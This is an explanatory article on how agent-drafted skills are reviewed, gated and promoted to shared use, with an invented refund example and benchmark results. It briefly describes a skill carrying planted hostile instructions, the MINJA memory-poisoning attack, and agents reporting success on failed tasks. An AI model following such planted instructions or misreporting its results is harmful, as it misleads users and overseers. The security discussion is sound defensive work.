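# Approval gates and staged promotion of agent-written skills into shared use

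## What an agent-written skill is and how it comes to be shared

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps, calling tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026), which describes a commercial service that automates skill writing, notes that in most deployments a person writes each skill. Agents can now draft skills from records of their own finished work, and companies have built ways to pass a skill from one employee to a team or the whole organization. A promotion is a step that makes a skill usable or available to more people, and a gate is a check the skill must pass before it is promoted.

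Skills exist because an agent starts every run from the same model and prompt, so it has to solve again any problem it solved in an earlier run. Tools do not help with this, since a tool only makes an action possible. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a skill records when to take actions, in what order, and how to tell that they worked.

### The folder and how an agent loads it

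Every skill has a main file, SKILL.md, which contains a name and a description, followed by instructions. A skill can also include scripts, reference documents and templates. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once (its context), so an agent with many skills does not read them all in full. According to Agent Skills, the format's official site, skills load in three stages. At startup, the agent reads only the name and description of each skill. When a task matches a description, it reads the whole SKILL.md. It opens the other files or runs the scripts only when the instructions require it.

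*Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), Anthropic's post explaining the format, uses a skill for PDF documents as its example. The skill's main file points to a separate file on filling in forms, which Anthropic's model Claude opens only when it has a form to fill. The skill also includes a script that extracts the form fields, and Claude can run this script without reading it.

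A skill's description triggers its use, so one loosely worded sentence can bring a long procedure into tasks where it doesn't apply. A reviewer who has read SKILL.md also may not have read the code that will run.

Researchers also use "skill" more broadly. Li (2026) surveyed 124 papers in *Dynamic Agent Skills* and found six senses of the word, from program functions to trained additions to a model's weights. Company libraries hold one of these kinds, the SKILL.md folder.

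### From a finished task to a draft

In an invented example, a support worker in a retailer's Dublin office asks an agent to refund a customer who was charged twice. The agent finds the order, tries to issue the refund and gets an error. After some searching, it learns that the accounting system requires a credit note for value-added tax (VAT) before it releases a refund. The agent files the note and the refund goes through.

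The agent then drafts a skill with the description "Use when a customer asks for money back". The steps are to open the order, look up account 4471-0982, file a VAT credit note, issue the refund and email a confirmation. The next worker handling a double charge would not have to repeat the search. But the draft contains one customer's account number, and the VAT step is right only for European orders, because the retailer's American orders carry no VAT.

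Agents come to draft skills in several ways. The simplest is for a user to ask. Anthropic suggests having Claude capture its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill as it works. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, may itself offer to save its approach after a hard problem. *Auto Memory*, an experimental feature of the command-line agent Gemini CLI, works in the background on transcripts of old sessions. It considers only sessions that have at least ten user messages and have been idle for three hours. It looks for recurring procedures and, by default, drafts a skill only when the evidence is strong.

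The service that Chalef and colleagues built at Zep AI requires stronger evidence. It stores each attempt as an ordered list of events with an outcome, and a success can support a new skill only if a tool, an authorized person or an external system has confirmed the success. One language model role drafts the skill, cites the events behind each claim, and replaces names and identifiers with placeholders, and another role checks the claims against the events.

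On the refund draft, that process should replace the account number with "the customer's account". The VAT step is harder because the events support it. The accounting system did reject the refund until the note existed, and a record of one Dublin refund contains nothing about American orders. Chalef and colleagues recognize this risk in any skill based on a single case. They limit such a skill to the tools and environments in its evidence, which would help here only if the record included the region.

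A draft skill is a candidate until it is admitted to a library, and no agent can load it before then. Admission is the decision to make it available. Gemini CLI holds candidates in an inbox, where the user can read each one and promote or discard it. Zep's service leaves candidates out of search results. Hermes can skip this stage because a skill is live as soon as its folder is in the right directory, although Nous Research's *Skills System* mentions an approval gate that users can switch on for what the agent writes.

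A skill can be admitted in one library and still be a candidate in another. In Zep's service, when someone publishes a skill from one agent's library to another's, the copy arrives as a candidate and has to satisfy the second library's rules. The refund skill could be in daily use in Dublin while the company as a whole has not yet decided whether to admit it.

### What can be wrong with it

A gate might catch six kinds of defect, and the refund draft could have any of them.

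- It does not work. An agent can report success for a task that failed, so the draft may describe a refund that never reached the customer. Or the accounting system may have changed since.
- It works but breaks other tasks. Suppose agents in the Ohio office issued refunds correctly before the skill arrived. With it, they file VAT notes for sales that had no VAT. A task that succeeded before a change to the library and fails after it is a regression. Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, saw something similar with unchecked notes on a test of work in medical records. The model DeepSeek V4 Flash got 47.7% of tasks right unaided, and 35.0% on average once it had added a correction note after each failure. Results varied widely between runs, and another model, gpt-oss-120b, barely moved.
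- It conflicts with another skill. The finance team may already have a skill under which large refunds wait for a manager, while the new one sends the money at once. Each is sound alone. When Zep's service records a conflict, it drops the affected skill from search until someone or something resolves it.
- It triggers on the wrong tasks. "Asks for money back" also fits a customer who is disputing the charge through a bank, and a refund on top of that would pay the customer twice. The cure is a narrower description, whereas the Ohio problem needs a change to the steps, because an American refund is a refund. Li reports that choosing from a flat list of skills can get worse as the list grows.
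- It leaks private data. The account number goes to every agent that loads the skill.
- It carries hostile instructions. Suppose the customer's email asked for a copy of every confirmation to go to a second address, and the agent wrote that down as a step. Chalef and colleagues count this among the main threats to any service that learns from records of work, since those records contain text that outsiders control. They cite an attack called MINJA, in which an attacker with no access to an agent's memory sends it ordinary queries and gets the agent to write the malicious records itself.

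Whether a problem is noticed depends on the person or test checking the skill. Almost any reader would notice the account number. The VAT step looks correct to the Dublin worker, who has only handled European orders, and it would also pass a test on a set of Irish refunds. The extra email address could easily look like office routine.

### The ladder of reach

Reach is the number of people whose agents can load a skill. In Claude's business plans, reach increases in distinct steps. The table draws on Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude* and *Provision and manage skills for your organization*.

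| Reach | Whose agents can load it | How it gets switched on | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | The author's | The author turns it on | None |
| Named colleagues | Those of the people named | Each recipient turns it on | None |
| A group | Those of the group's members | Each member turns it on | None, once an administrator has allowed group sharing |
| Organization library | Everyone's, or those of chosen groups | People install it, or the organization installs it by default or requires it | An owner's, if the organization requires review |

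Administrators can also skip these stages and add a skill directly to everyone's list, which is called provisioning. Glean, which offers a similar feature, advises its customers to share a new skill with a small group, confirm that it works as expected, and only then share it more widely.

As a skill is shared more widely, a mistake in it can affect more people. One wrong VAT entry in Dublin is a nuisance, but the same entry from every American office is an accounting problem. Agents may also write further skills based on work they did with the faulty one.

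Sharing also changes what the user knows. The Dublin worker watched the refund happen and would recognize the account number as belonging to one customer. A colleague who receives the skill sees a name and a description, and may well take the rest on trust. Anthropic tells users to read a skill's files before enabling it, even when it comes from a colleague, but probably not many busy people will. An Anthropic course lesson on governing customizations warns of untested workflows spreading to teams that assume somebody reviewed them. Once an organization installs a skill by default, recipients no longer decide whether to start using it.

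Still, most of a skill's value comes from sharing it, and sharing also exposes defects. In *Agent Skills*, a post for the foundation that now hosts the format, Jones points out that a workflow on one person's laptop has a limited audience, and that colleagues run into exceptions the author never considered. Jones also reports that engineers at the payments company Block share an internal marketplace of hundreds of skills. The first person able to see that the VAT step is wrong may be the first American to use the skill, and that person can't use it while a gate keeps it in Dublin.

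### How the format developed

Gates on agent-written skills are older than the SKILL.md file. Voyager, a 2023 agent that used the language model GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft, wrote small programs for tasks such as crafting a sword. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a paper that builds on it, describes how a critic agent checked every attempt and returned failures with feedback for another try. Only programs that had done their task entered the skill library. *Voyager* (2023) lists this check and the library among the features that the earlier agent AutoGPT lacked. The check established that a program did its own task but not whether adding it would harm other tasks, and there was no workforce of strangers relying on the programs.

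Of the 124 papers in Li's survey, two date from 2023, none from 2024, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

When Anthropic introduced Agent Skills in October 2025, it said it hoped agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. On December 18, 2025, it published the format as an open standard so that other companies' agents could load the same skill folders. The same update let administrators on its Team and Enterprise plans manage skills for their whole organization from one place, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic makes agent Skills an open standard* (2025). In that report, Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, doubted that a single vendor could set an industry standard a second time, after Anthropic's earlier success with a protocol for connecting agents to tools.

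Anthropic gave the Agent Skills format to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, on October 22, 2026. By then, more than 70 agent platforms had adopted it. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports one million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. It also proposes that the project's roadmap include security guidance for people who write and install skills.

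The standard covers how to package a skill and how an agent loads it, but as Chalef and colleagues point out, it does not define how to verify or govern one. Each product and company therefore has to decide what checks a skill like the Dublin draft should pass before others can use it.

### Five views on what should decide

The people who build and run these systems disagree about how a skill should be admitted to shared use. Some want a named person to read and approve each skill before other people's agents can load it. Others want a central team to build or vet every skill, and would let employees load only what that team has released. A common view among researchers is that a skill should be admitted if tests show that it improves performance on tasks that weren't used to write it and breaks nothing that already worked. Supporters of probation would admit a skill early at a low rank,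 then promote or remove it based on its record in real use. Some organizations let anyone publish to everyone and use an automatic security scan to stop skills that look malicious.

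## The case for a person approving each skill

Mistakes like the VAT step in the refund draft make organizations want a person to approve each skill. The step looks correct to anyone who has handled only European orders, but an accountant who handles the American business would strike it out in seconds. Whether a procedure is right often depends on facts that the people who do the work know but that appear nowhere in an agent's record, such as which customers are exceptions or which rule changed last month.

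A bad skill also lasts longer than a bad answer. OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, a June 2026 launch post from the open-source AI agent project, argues that a user can ignore one bad answer, but a bad skill can become part of how the agent does a task from then on.

*Prompts are Process*, a page in the public handbook of the software company GitLab, argues that a skill is a set of instructions for repeated work, which companies already call a process, and that a department's processes together are its strategy in practice. The head of the department is responsible for that strategy. If a useful skill spreads without anyone agreeing to it, a hundred people can end up working in a way the head never chose.

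The strongest argument for having a person approve each skill is probably that a person can make and answer for decisions that no test can settle. Suppose a retailer has two refund skills, one that pays at once and one that waits for a manager, and both run without error. Choosing between them means deciding how much money the company will risk to spare customers a wait, and the company needs to know whom to ask about that decision later.

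Even services that can admit skills automatically keep a person at some steps. In Chalef and colleagues' service, a library can admit its own agent's skills without human approval, but sharing a skill with another library requires it. A library can also require approval for any skill that uses particular tools, which might include the payment system in the retailer's case. The reviewer sees a new skill together with all related changes, including any conflict, and must accept or refuse the whole set.

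### Review in Claude

Claude's Team and Enterprise plans have three settings for publishing skills to the organization's library. Under "Requires review", an owner of the organization's account must approve each submission. "Open" requires no approval, and "Off" stops members from publishing. Team plans and Enterprise plans that use Anthropic's security scan generally default to "Open". As a result, many companies will require approval only if an administrator chooses that setting.

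Suppose the retailer requires a person to approve each skill. The Dublin worker opens the refund skill, clicks "Publish to org" and proposes how colleagues should get it: available to install, installed by default, or required. The worker can also write release notes for the reviewer. While the request is pending, Anthropic lets the author keep using and editing a private copy, or withdraw the submission. The reviewer reads a fixed version that those edits don't change. Otherwise, an author could add a line after the review and it would be published as approved.

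The reviewer is an owner or someone whose role includes managing the library. The request shows who submitted the skill, every file in the folder and, if the organization uses the security scan, its result. For a new version of a published skill, it also shows what changed. Claude may also list up to three existing skills that the submission seems to duplicate, with a reason and a link for each. These hints don't block approval, and the author never sees them. For the refund draft, the hints might include the finance team's skill for large refunds, which would help a reviewer who didn't know about it, although Claude is checking for duplicates, not contradictions.

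The reviewer can then approve the skill for everyone or for certain groups, or request changes and explain them in a note. If a submission fails the security scan, the reviewer can't approve it until the author fixes it and submits it again. Each later version goes through the same review, and colleagues keep using the approved version in the meantime.

Anthropic uses a different arrangement for Claude Tag, a beta product in which Claude works in a company's team channels. Anthropic's *Set up a skills repository Claude can update* explains how a company can keep its skills in a repository, a store of files that records every change. Claude drafts an improvement as a pull request, a proposed change that people can read line by line and then close or merge into the shared files. The change reaches the channels only after a person merges it. Claude drafts these improvements only on request,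 but a team can make a standing request, such as a review of the week's corrections every Friday.

### Authors who approve their own skills

A second reader is useful because authors tend to overlook gaps in their own knowledge, as the Dublin worker did with American orders. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for administrators, recommends that authors not review their own skills.

Anthropic's publishing process apparently doesn't require this of owners. According to Anthropic's help page, people who can review requests skip review for their own skills, which go straight into the library after the security scan, if there is one. But according to an Anthropic course lesson, every submission waits for an approver and no one can approve their own.

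The dates don't show whether the help page or the course lesson is current. The help page had the same sentence on November 13 and November 27, 2026, and the lesson was also online on November 27. The help page is the better guide because it describes what happens when an owner clicks the button. Both could be accurate descriptions of the same software, since nobody "approves" a skill that never enters the queue. A company that wants a second person to read its owners' skills should test the process from an owner's account before relying on it.

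Owners have other ways around a check. They can provision a skill directly, which lets everyone's agents load it immediately. By late November, they could also override a security block on a skill they had uploaded themselves, which Anthropic had not allowed two weeks earlier. As a result, the people who can share a skill most widely face the fewest checks. That may be fine in a ten-person firm whose owner knows all the work. In a large company, the account owner is often an IT administrator, who is no more likely than the Dublin worker to know how American sales tax works.

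Agent-written skills make the separation between author and reviewer harder to define, because the author is a program. The Dublin worker who asked for the refund skill didn't write it and can honestly review it, but that worker also watched the task succeed and shares the agent's blind spot. With Claude Tag, the person who asked for a pull request could also merge it, unless the company's repository settings require someone else to do it.

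### OpenClaw's proposals

OpenClaw originally put its gate earlier, at the point where an agent could first use its own draft. The agent saved the draft as PROPOSAL.md, which had no effect until someone applied it, because agents load only SKILL.md. The user could read the draft and any templates or scripts that came with it, then apply it, skip it or tell the agent what to change. OpenClaw's launch post gave the most emphasis to requesting changes, because generated drafts are often almost right.

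OpenClaw's *How Skill Workshop works* says that a draft starts as pending. If the user applies it, the system runs a security scan, writes the text into the live skill and marks the draft as applied. The user can instead reject the draft or quarantine it, for instance while someone looks into a security concern. If the draft updates an existing skill and that skill changes before the user decides, the draft becomes stale and the user can no longer apply it.

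OpenClaw detected such changes with a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file's contents and that changes if even one character does. Each update carried the hash of the skill it would replace. Suppose the agent proposes a tidier refund skill on Monday, and on Tuesday the user adds a line to the live skill that sends large refunds to a manager. Applying Monday's draft on Wednesday would delete that line without anyone having decided to remove it. OpenClaw would reject the draft because its hash would no longer match that of the live skill.

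According to the release notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, a user's decision on a draft covered only the exact revision they had reviewed, and any later revision went back to the user for review.

None of this guaranteed that a person had decided anything. Under the defaults in OpenClaw's *Self-learning and approval settings*, the agent could apply its own proposals without asking, and its background reviews could edit learned skills without a proposal. A user who wanted the final say had to change both settings. OpenClaw also told agents not to edit skill files directly during ordinary work, but this rule was only an instruction in the prompt, and *Proposal content, support files, and the agent tool* acknowledges that the software could not enforce it.

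MemClaw's *Lifecycle & governance* describes a stricter design for a service that drafts skills from many agents' work. Once a company turns on the drafting feature, any skill that an agent writes starts as "staged". Other agents never receive staged skills, and by default only an administrator can make one active. If an administrator rejects a skill that the service drafted, the service waits for a set period before drafting it again, so reviewers don't have to keep refusing it.

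OpenClaw has since stopped asking for approval by default. Version 2026.8.1 made learning automatic on new installations. A beta version of October 15, 2026 removed proposals, according to ClawDocs' *Skill Workshop*, a community guide. The beta also turned learning off for upgrading users who had chosen to review proposals, so they did not receive unreviewed changes.

OpenClaw's current documentation, *Skill Workshop*, describes a system in which the agent's changes take effect at once and can be undone, because OpenClaw saves the previous version each time. Review has returned as an option called "propose" mode, in which background learning saves drafts for the user to apply or discard. OpenClaw does not notify the user about these drafts, and it stops saving new ones once 50 are waiting.

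This is weak evidence against sign-off for shared skills. A learned skill in OpenClaw belongs to one agent, and the person who can press Undo has usually seen that agent make a mistake. When a hundred colleagues load a skill, most won't know it changed, let alone which change to undo.

OpenClaw servers that several people share have a separate route for adding skills. OpenClaw's *Personal library authoring* explains that a person can ask the agent for a skill, which goes into that person's own library as soon as it passes validation and a scan. No one approves a draft, but the request has to come from a logged-in person in the current conversation, so scheduled jobs and background reviews can't publish anything this way. The person may never have read the skill they asked for. Sharing the skill lets the team use it, and only an administrator can transfer its management to the team.

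### GitLab's owners

GitLab lets employees do as they like with skills for their own use, and with a small pilot group. It requires approval when someone wants a skill to become the standard version for other people. GitLab then asks who will own it, and the answer depends on what the skill is for:

- A skill for working on one code repository belongs to the people who maintain that repository. They review it as they would any other change.
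- A skill for one department's work belongs to the head of the department. An "AI Transformation Owner" who works inside the department maintains it and reviews colleagues' proposals.
- A skill for the whole company belongs to a central team, such as the one responsible for communications.

The author should also be able to confirm that the owner wants the department to work this way. An owner who agrees takes over the standard version, and the author keeps the personal one. The owner can turn down a skill that works well if it conflicts with how the department wants to operate or if other changes are more urgent.

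An approver decides once, but a skill's owner at GitLab has to keep it correct as the work changes. In Claude, a published skill stays in the library under the organization's management after its author leaves. Unless the company also names an owner, as Anthropic's guide for administrators recommends, it could have a record of who approved the refund skill but nobody responsible for fixing it.

For a company-wide skill like a standard way to summarize meetings, GitLab wants a first version out quickly and accepts broad feedback in place of an executive's approval, because such a skill changes no department's strategy. It asks for heavier review of anything involving sensitive data, regulated work or commitments to customers. The refund skill would probably need that review even if only one team used it.

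Software can enforce only part of this policy. GitLab's *Governance posture*, a companion page, finds that code repositories support it best, because a file named CODEOWNERS lists who is responsible for what and a skill changes only when someone merges the change. Glean also fits well, because by default its members can build agents and share them with individual teammates but can't publish them to the company, and a department can have its own moderator.

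GitLab's controls were weakest in Claude. It turned off organization-wide sharing there, but found that it could not technically restrict a skill to one department, so it had to rely on the owner's authority. Anthropic has since partly fixed this by letting reviewers approve a skill for chosen groups only. But an author can still share a skill with named colleagues without approval, and could reach much of another department one person at a time. GitLab's policy also covers prompts that employees paste from their private notes, which no administrator setting can control.

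GitLab expects some employees to call this bureaucracy. It argues that ownership is faster once it exists, because one change to the standard skill updates it for everyone who uses it. GitLab gives no figures, and whether ownership is faster must depend on how long people wait for an owner to decide.

### Checklists for reviewers

Anthropic's guide for administrators includes an eight-step review checklist. The reviewer reads every file in the skill's folder and runs any scripts in an isolated sandbox to check that their behavior matches the skill's description. The reviewer then searches for instructions to ignore safety rules or hide actions from users, for network connections, and for passwords or access keys in the text. The remaining steps are to list the tools and commands the skill uses, check where its links lead, and look for steps that read sensitive data and then send it somewhere.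 Anthropic advises particular care with skills that both read files and use the network.

A careful reviewer who followed these steps should notice that the refund draft sends a copy of each confirmation to an outside email address. No step mentions customer account numbers, but anyone who reads the whole file will see the one it contains. The VAT step would pass all eight checks because this is a security checklist.

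Anthropic tests correctness separately from the security checklist. The author supplies three to five sample requests for each skill, including some that should not trigger it. Testers then check whether the skill loads at the right times, works alone and alongside other skills, and produces correct results. An administrator who carefully completed only the security checklist could still let the VAT error reach Ohio.

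Sign-off therefore depends heavily on who the reviewer is. In the course lesson, Anthropic uses an example company called Pluto, where a named reviewer in each group checks anything that will be shared outside it. That reviewer knows the group's work, but for the refund skill, the reviewer under Pluto's rule would probably be someone in Dublin. Someone who works where the skill is going is best placed to find the fault, so a company could also ask for a reviewer from there.

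In *Reviewing and publishing skills for your organization*, the legal research company vLex strongly recommends that reviewers try a skill in a conversation before approving it for client-facing work, although this step is optional. Reviewers also check whether a skill's description is accurate. If they reject a skill, they should tell its builder specifically what to change.

### What reading can find

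A reviewer can find some defects by reading a skill, but others appear only when an agent uses it. This table separates the two based on how agents load and use skills, not on experimental results.

| Defect | What a reader can see | What takes a run |
|---|---|---|
| It does not work | Missing files, contradictory steps, a system the reader knows has changed | Whether the refund goes through |
| It breaks other tasks | A step that is wrong for cases the reader knows | Effects on tasks the reader did not think of |
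| It conflicts with another skill | A contradiction, if the reader has both skills | Which skill the agent follows |
| It triggers on the wrong tasks | A vague description | Which real requests make the agent load it |
| It leaks private data | Names, account numbers and passwords in the text | Data that a script collects and sends |
| It carries hostile instructions | A plain order, such as copying emails to a stranger | Harmful behavior hidden in code, if the run sets it off |

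Reading a skill works best for catching private data and plainly worded hostile instructions, and worst for predicting when the agent will load the skill. A reviewer can suspect that "asks for money back" is too broad, but can't tell from the text alone whether the agent will load the skill for a bank dispute, because that also depends on the model and on every other description in the library. The VAT error falls in between because catching it depends on the reviewer's background. An American accountant would find it obvious, but most people in Dublin would miss it.

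*SkillSpec* (2026) provides indirect evidence about human reviewers. It tests a program that looks for defects in skills, with people checking its reports. They confirmed 763 defects in 239 skills. About 67% of the program's reports of faulty code were right, but only 55% of its reports of faulty workflows, meaning the steps the agent should follow. People can evidently judge a specific report, and they are needed to do so because nearly half of the workflow reports were false. But confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one in a file that looks clean. The best test of reviewers would be to give them skills with known faults and count how many they find.

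The VAT step leaves out a necessary constraint, which is one of the four kinds of defect in *SkillSpec*. A reader has to notice that the phrase "for European orders only" is missing, and nothing on the page draws attention to the omission.

Most skills have faults that are visible in their text. Hong (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, collected advice on writing skills from 29 sources and built a program to find violations of it. More than 99% of the SKILL.md files had at least one violation, and their authors rarely fixed them in later versions. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) applied 31 automatic checks to a sample of 10,000 skills and found at least one defect in 89% to 95% of them, depending on how strict the settings were. Many of these faults are matters of form, such as a description of the wrong length, and a skill can have several and still work. A reviewer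 who rejected every skill with a visible fault would approve almost none. Since a program can find these faults, a reviewer's time is better spent checking whether the steps are right.

*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) reports a more worrying result. It tested whether a reader can tell from the text alone which of two skills will work better. The language model GPT-5.4, standing in for a human reader, picked the skill it expected to perform better from each pair. Both skills in a pair had been drawn by the same model from the same set of tasks. When their real performance differed by at least five percentage points, GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 15.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

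This result may not apply to an accountant looking for a wrong step in a skill, because it comes from GPT-5.4 choosing the better of two skills. Still, it is a reason to be wary of approving skills because they read well. A score that far below chance also means that the text contained information about which skill would work, and that the model drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Reviewers may do better with a narrow question, such as "For which orders is this step wrong?", than with "Does this look right?" *SkillEval* (2026) scores a skill separately on when it applies, the quality of its content, how well it guides the agent's actions, and how robust it is. These scores reflected how useful the skill later proved, but neither paper tested narrower questions on people.

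Interviews with five skill developers in *SkillLens* (2026) suggest that a reviewer also needs to see the case behind a skill. The developers' main difficulty was working out which errors and skills deserved attention, understanding the errors from specific cases, and deciding how to revise the skills from one run to the next, rather than editing a skill in isolation. With Claude Tag, each pull request links back to the conversation that prompted it, so the reviewer can look up the case. An owner reviewing the refund skill in Claude's publishing queue would learn that it came from a single Dublin refund only if the worker said so in the release notes.

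## The case for sharing only skills that a central team has vetted

Supporters of a central team think that reviewing a finished draft comes too late. They would let an agent write any skill for its own user, but they want every skill shared with other people to come from a dedicated team that builds skills itself or takes promising drafts apart and rebuilds them.

Such a team would treat the Dublin refund draft as a tip that some refunds need a credit note. It would then read the finance department's refund policy, find out which countries need the note, and write the steps from that. Anthropic's *skills as institutional knowledge*, a lesson on rules that a company enforces inconsistently, recommends a similar method, in which an engineer writes the skill from the policy owner's source with Claude's help, then asks for the task in several ways to confirm that the skill loads each time. When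 the policy changes, its owner signs off on the new version. A refund skill written this way should cover Ohio from the start.

A central team also sees the whole library, while a reviewer usually sees one submission at a time. Anthropic warns that without some control, a company can end up with tens of near-duplicate skills. Anthropic's course lesson on governing customizations calls this arrangement "Centralized" and recommends it to companies where a staffed team already controls how internal tools are made and spread.

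### How an administrator provisions a skill

In Claude, the centralized arrangement means turning off both skill sharing between colleagues and publishing to the organization's library. The only remaining route is provisioning, which Anthropic describes in these steps:

1. An owner turns on code execution and skills for the organization, because skills can't run without them.
2. An owner uploads a zip file that contains a SKILL.md, or creates a skill by typing its name and description into a form. According to the course lesson, anyone whose role includes managing the library can also do this.
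3. The skill immediately appears in everyone's list, already switched on. People who use the same account in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, get it there too, unless the company turns off syncing.
4. Each person can read the skill and switch it off, but can't delete it. A mark shows that an owner provisioned it.

Enterprise plans can also limit a skill to a group. The owner bundles it into a plugin, a package of skills and other components, and assigns the plugin to the group, so nobody else sees the skill. This takes little effort and limits the harm from mistakes that the team misses. If the retailer gave the refund skill only to its European support staff, the VAT step would do no harm in Ohio even if nobody had noticed it.

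Removing a skill from the library permanently deletes it and all its versions for everyone at once. A team that wants to withdraw a faulty skill and repair it should first save a copy elsewhere.

None of these steps involves a second reviewer. Anthropic advises owners to test a skill on their own account before provisioning it, but the software doesn't check whether they did. The process therefore depends on the team's competence and habits, and one hurried administrator with the right role could meet all the software's requirements alone. A team that wants a second reviewer has to arrange one itself, for example by keeping its skills in a repository and uploading only versions that a colleague has merged.

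The settings also leave gaps. Turning publishing off doesn't remove skills already in the library, so a company that centralizes late has to go through them by hand. By default, members can upload skill files to their personal lists, so the Dublin worker could email the refund skill to a colleague in Ohio, who could then load it. An owner can stop this by turning off user-created skills, but then people can't make skills for themselves. Claude apparently has no organization-wide setting that allows private skills but prevents people from passing them on.

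### Controls in other products

ChatGPT divides these permissions more finely. OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* lists separate permissions for creating and using skills, uploading them, sharing them, publishing them to the whole workspace, and installing them for other members so that ChatGPT uses them automatically. A company could let everyone create skills but allow only the central team to publish and install them. ChatGPT scans uploaded files, but OpenAI tells users not to let the scan replace their own review. Deletion is permanent, as it is in Claude.

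Cassidy, a smaller platform for workplace AI, gives recipients less choice and makes a distribution easier for administrators to reverse. People can't uninstall a skill that an administrator has distributed to them or their group. When the administrator ends the distribution, the skill and its published versions remain, so the team can fix it and send it out again. Cassidy also blocks distribution to people who lack permission to view the skill, and advises administrators to test it first with a representative user.

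To deploy a skill in PowerPoint, an administrator uploads a package and chooses either all users or particular people and groups. According to Microsoft's *Deploy organization skills for Copilot in PowerPoint*, the admin center validates the package first. A failure means the administrator must correct the package's structure or its manifest (a file that describes the contents), so a refund skill with the wrong VAT step could pass.

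### What SkillsBench found

The main evidence for the central team's view comes from *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures how much skills help agents. Contributors proposed 400 tasks in fields such as finance, science and office work, and the organizers kept 87. Each task runs in an isolated environment, and a test script checks whether the agent passed. Agents tried every task three times without skills and three times with curated skills, which people had selected and reviewed for that kind of task.

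Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. Gains ranged from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, the average gain was 16.2 points on 84 tasks with seven combinations.

In one task, agents had to use river data to find places at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised their statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With a curated skill that named the statistical distribution the US Geological Survey uses as its standard, the pass rate rose to 68.5%. The agents could do the calculation but did not know which distribution professionals expect.

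Skills that agents wrote for themselves did not help. In the February version, five combinations scored an average of 1.3 points lower with these skills than with no skill. In the current version, the losses were 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A company shouldn't expect a 16.6-point gain from its own central team. The organizers rejected tasks that agents could solve without procedural guidance, which left tasks where skills were likely to help. They also chose skills from the top quarter on a quality score, and these averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills.

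Even these skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. In the cases that Li and colleagues examined, the skill often prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked. Short and medium-length skills raised the pass rate by about 20 points, while the longest raised it by only 0.7, although only five tasks had skills that long. A central team may therefore gain little from putting a whole policy manual into one skill.

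Human-written skills aren't always good either. *SkillLearnBench* (2026), a later benchmark that reused some of these skills, found that some missed the hard part of the task. For instance, a travel-planning skill mostly explained how to run scripts that a capable agent could understand by reading them.

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) also supports having a central team limit the size of the library. In its tests, agents first had to load the curated skills, then could choose whether to load them, and then had to choose with distracting skills from a collection of 34,000 mixed in. Performance dropped substantially at each step. A team that keeps near-duplicates out of the library makes the good skills easier for agents to pick.

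The curated skills in SkillsBench came from public repositories and company partners, and reviewers ran agents with and without them before accepting a task. This is evidence for careful selection and testing by people who know the work, but SkillsBench did not compare a central team with any other arrangement. A department head at GitLab could select and test skills as well as a central team could, and perhaps better.

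### Skills written before the task and after it

The argument for a central team also depends on agents being poor authors of skills, and it matters when they write them. In SkillsBench's current version, one agent received the task, was told not to solve it, and wrote a skill for a fresh agent to use, so it had no finished attempt or test result to learn from. If the retailer's agent had written its refund skill this way, before the accounting system rejected anything, it would probably have left out the credit note.

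According to an article that the technology publisher O'Reilly reposted, one engineer raised this objection, arguing that the test resembles asking a model to think harder before starting. The engineer reported much stronger results with skills built from real debugging sessions. Those results are one person's replication, but the objection to the test's design is sound.

Some of the loss in SkillsBench also had little to do with what the skills contained. Li and colleagues audited 12 runs with OpenAI's Codex and Gemini CLI, and in 10 of them the agent neither read nor mentioned the skill. In one Claude Code run, the agent used up the trial writing the skill before it had produced an answer. Another skill seemed to use the wrong unit of length, which threw off the result by a factor of a thousand, but the organizers later changed that test to accept this interpretation of the units too.

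Unread skills can't be the whole explanation, though. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment tasks, agents loaded their self-written skills in 97.7% of runs, excluding runs that used the model Phi-4. The skills still rarely improved accuracy.

*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, May 2026) tested skills that agents write from experience. Its 180 tasks were divided into 30 families, and each family had three tasks to learn from and three harder ones for the final test. After each learning task, a model received a summary of the attempt and the checker's feedback, and could write or revise a skill. The skill library was then fixed for the final tasks, which placed the same procedure in a new setting, offered tempting shortcuts or required several skills at once. Some agents started with no skill and others with a curated one.

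The ten models were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither unrevised curated skills nor skills the agents wrote themselves helped reliably. The curated skills lowered the final success rate for seven models and raised it for two. When agents wrote their own skills and updated them after every attempt, five models did better than with no skill and three did worse. The average gain was 0.44 points, less than half a task out of 90.

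This is weaker evidence against curated skills than it looks, because Lei and colleagues deliberately left gaps in theirs to see whether agents would fill them. A central team would presumably try to avoid such gaps.

It also doesn't show whether agents can write good skills from verified successes. Many of the skills came from failed attempts because the agents solved fewer than half of the learning tasks. Chalef and colleagues' service, by contrast, counts only confirmed successes as support for a new skill.

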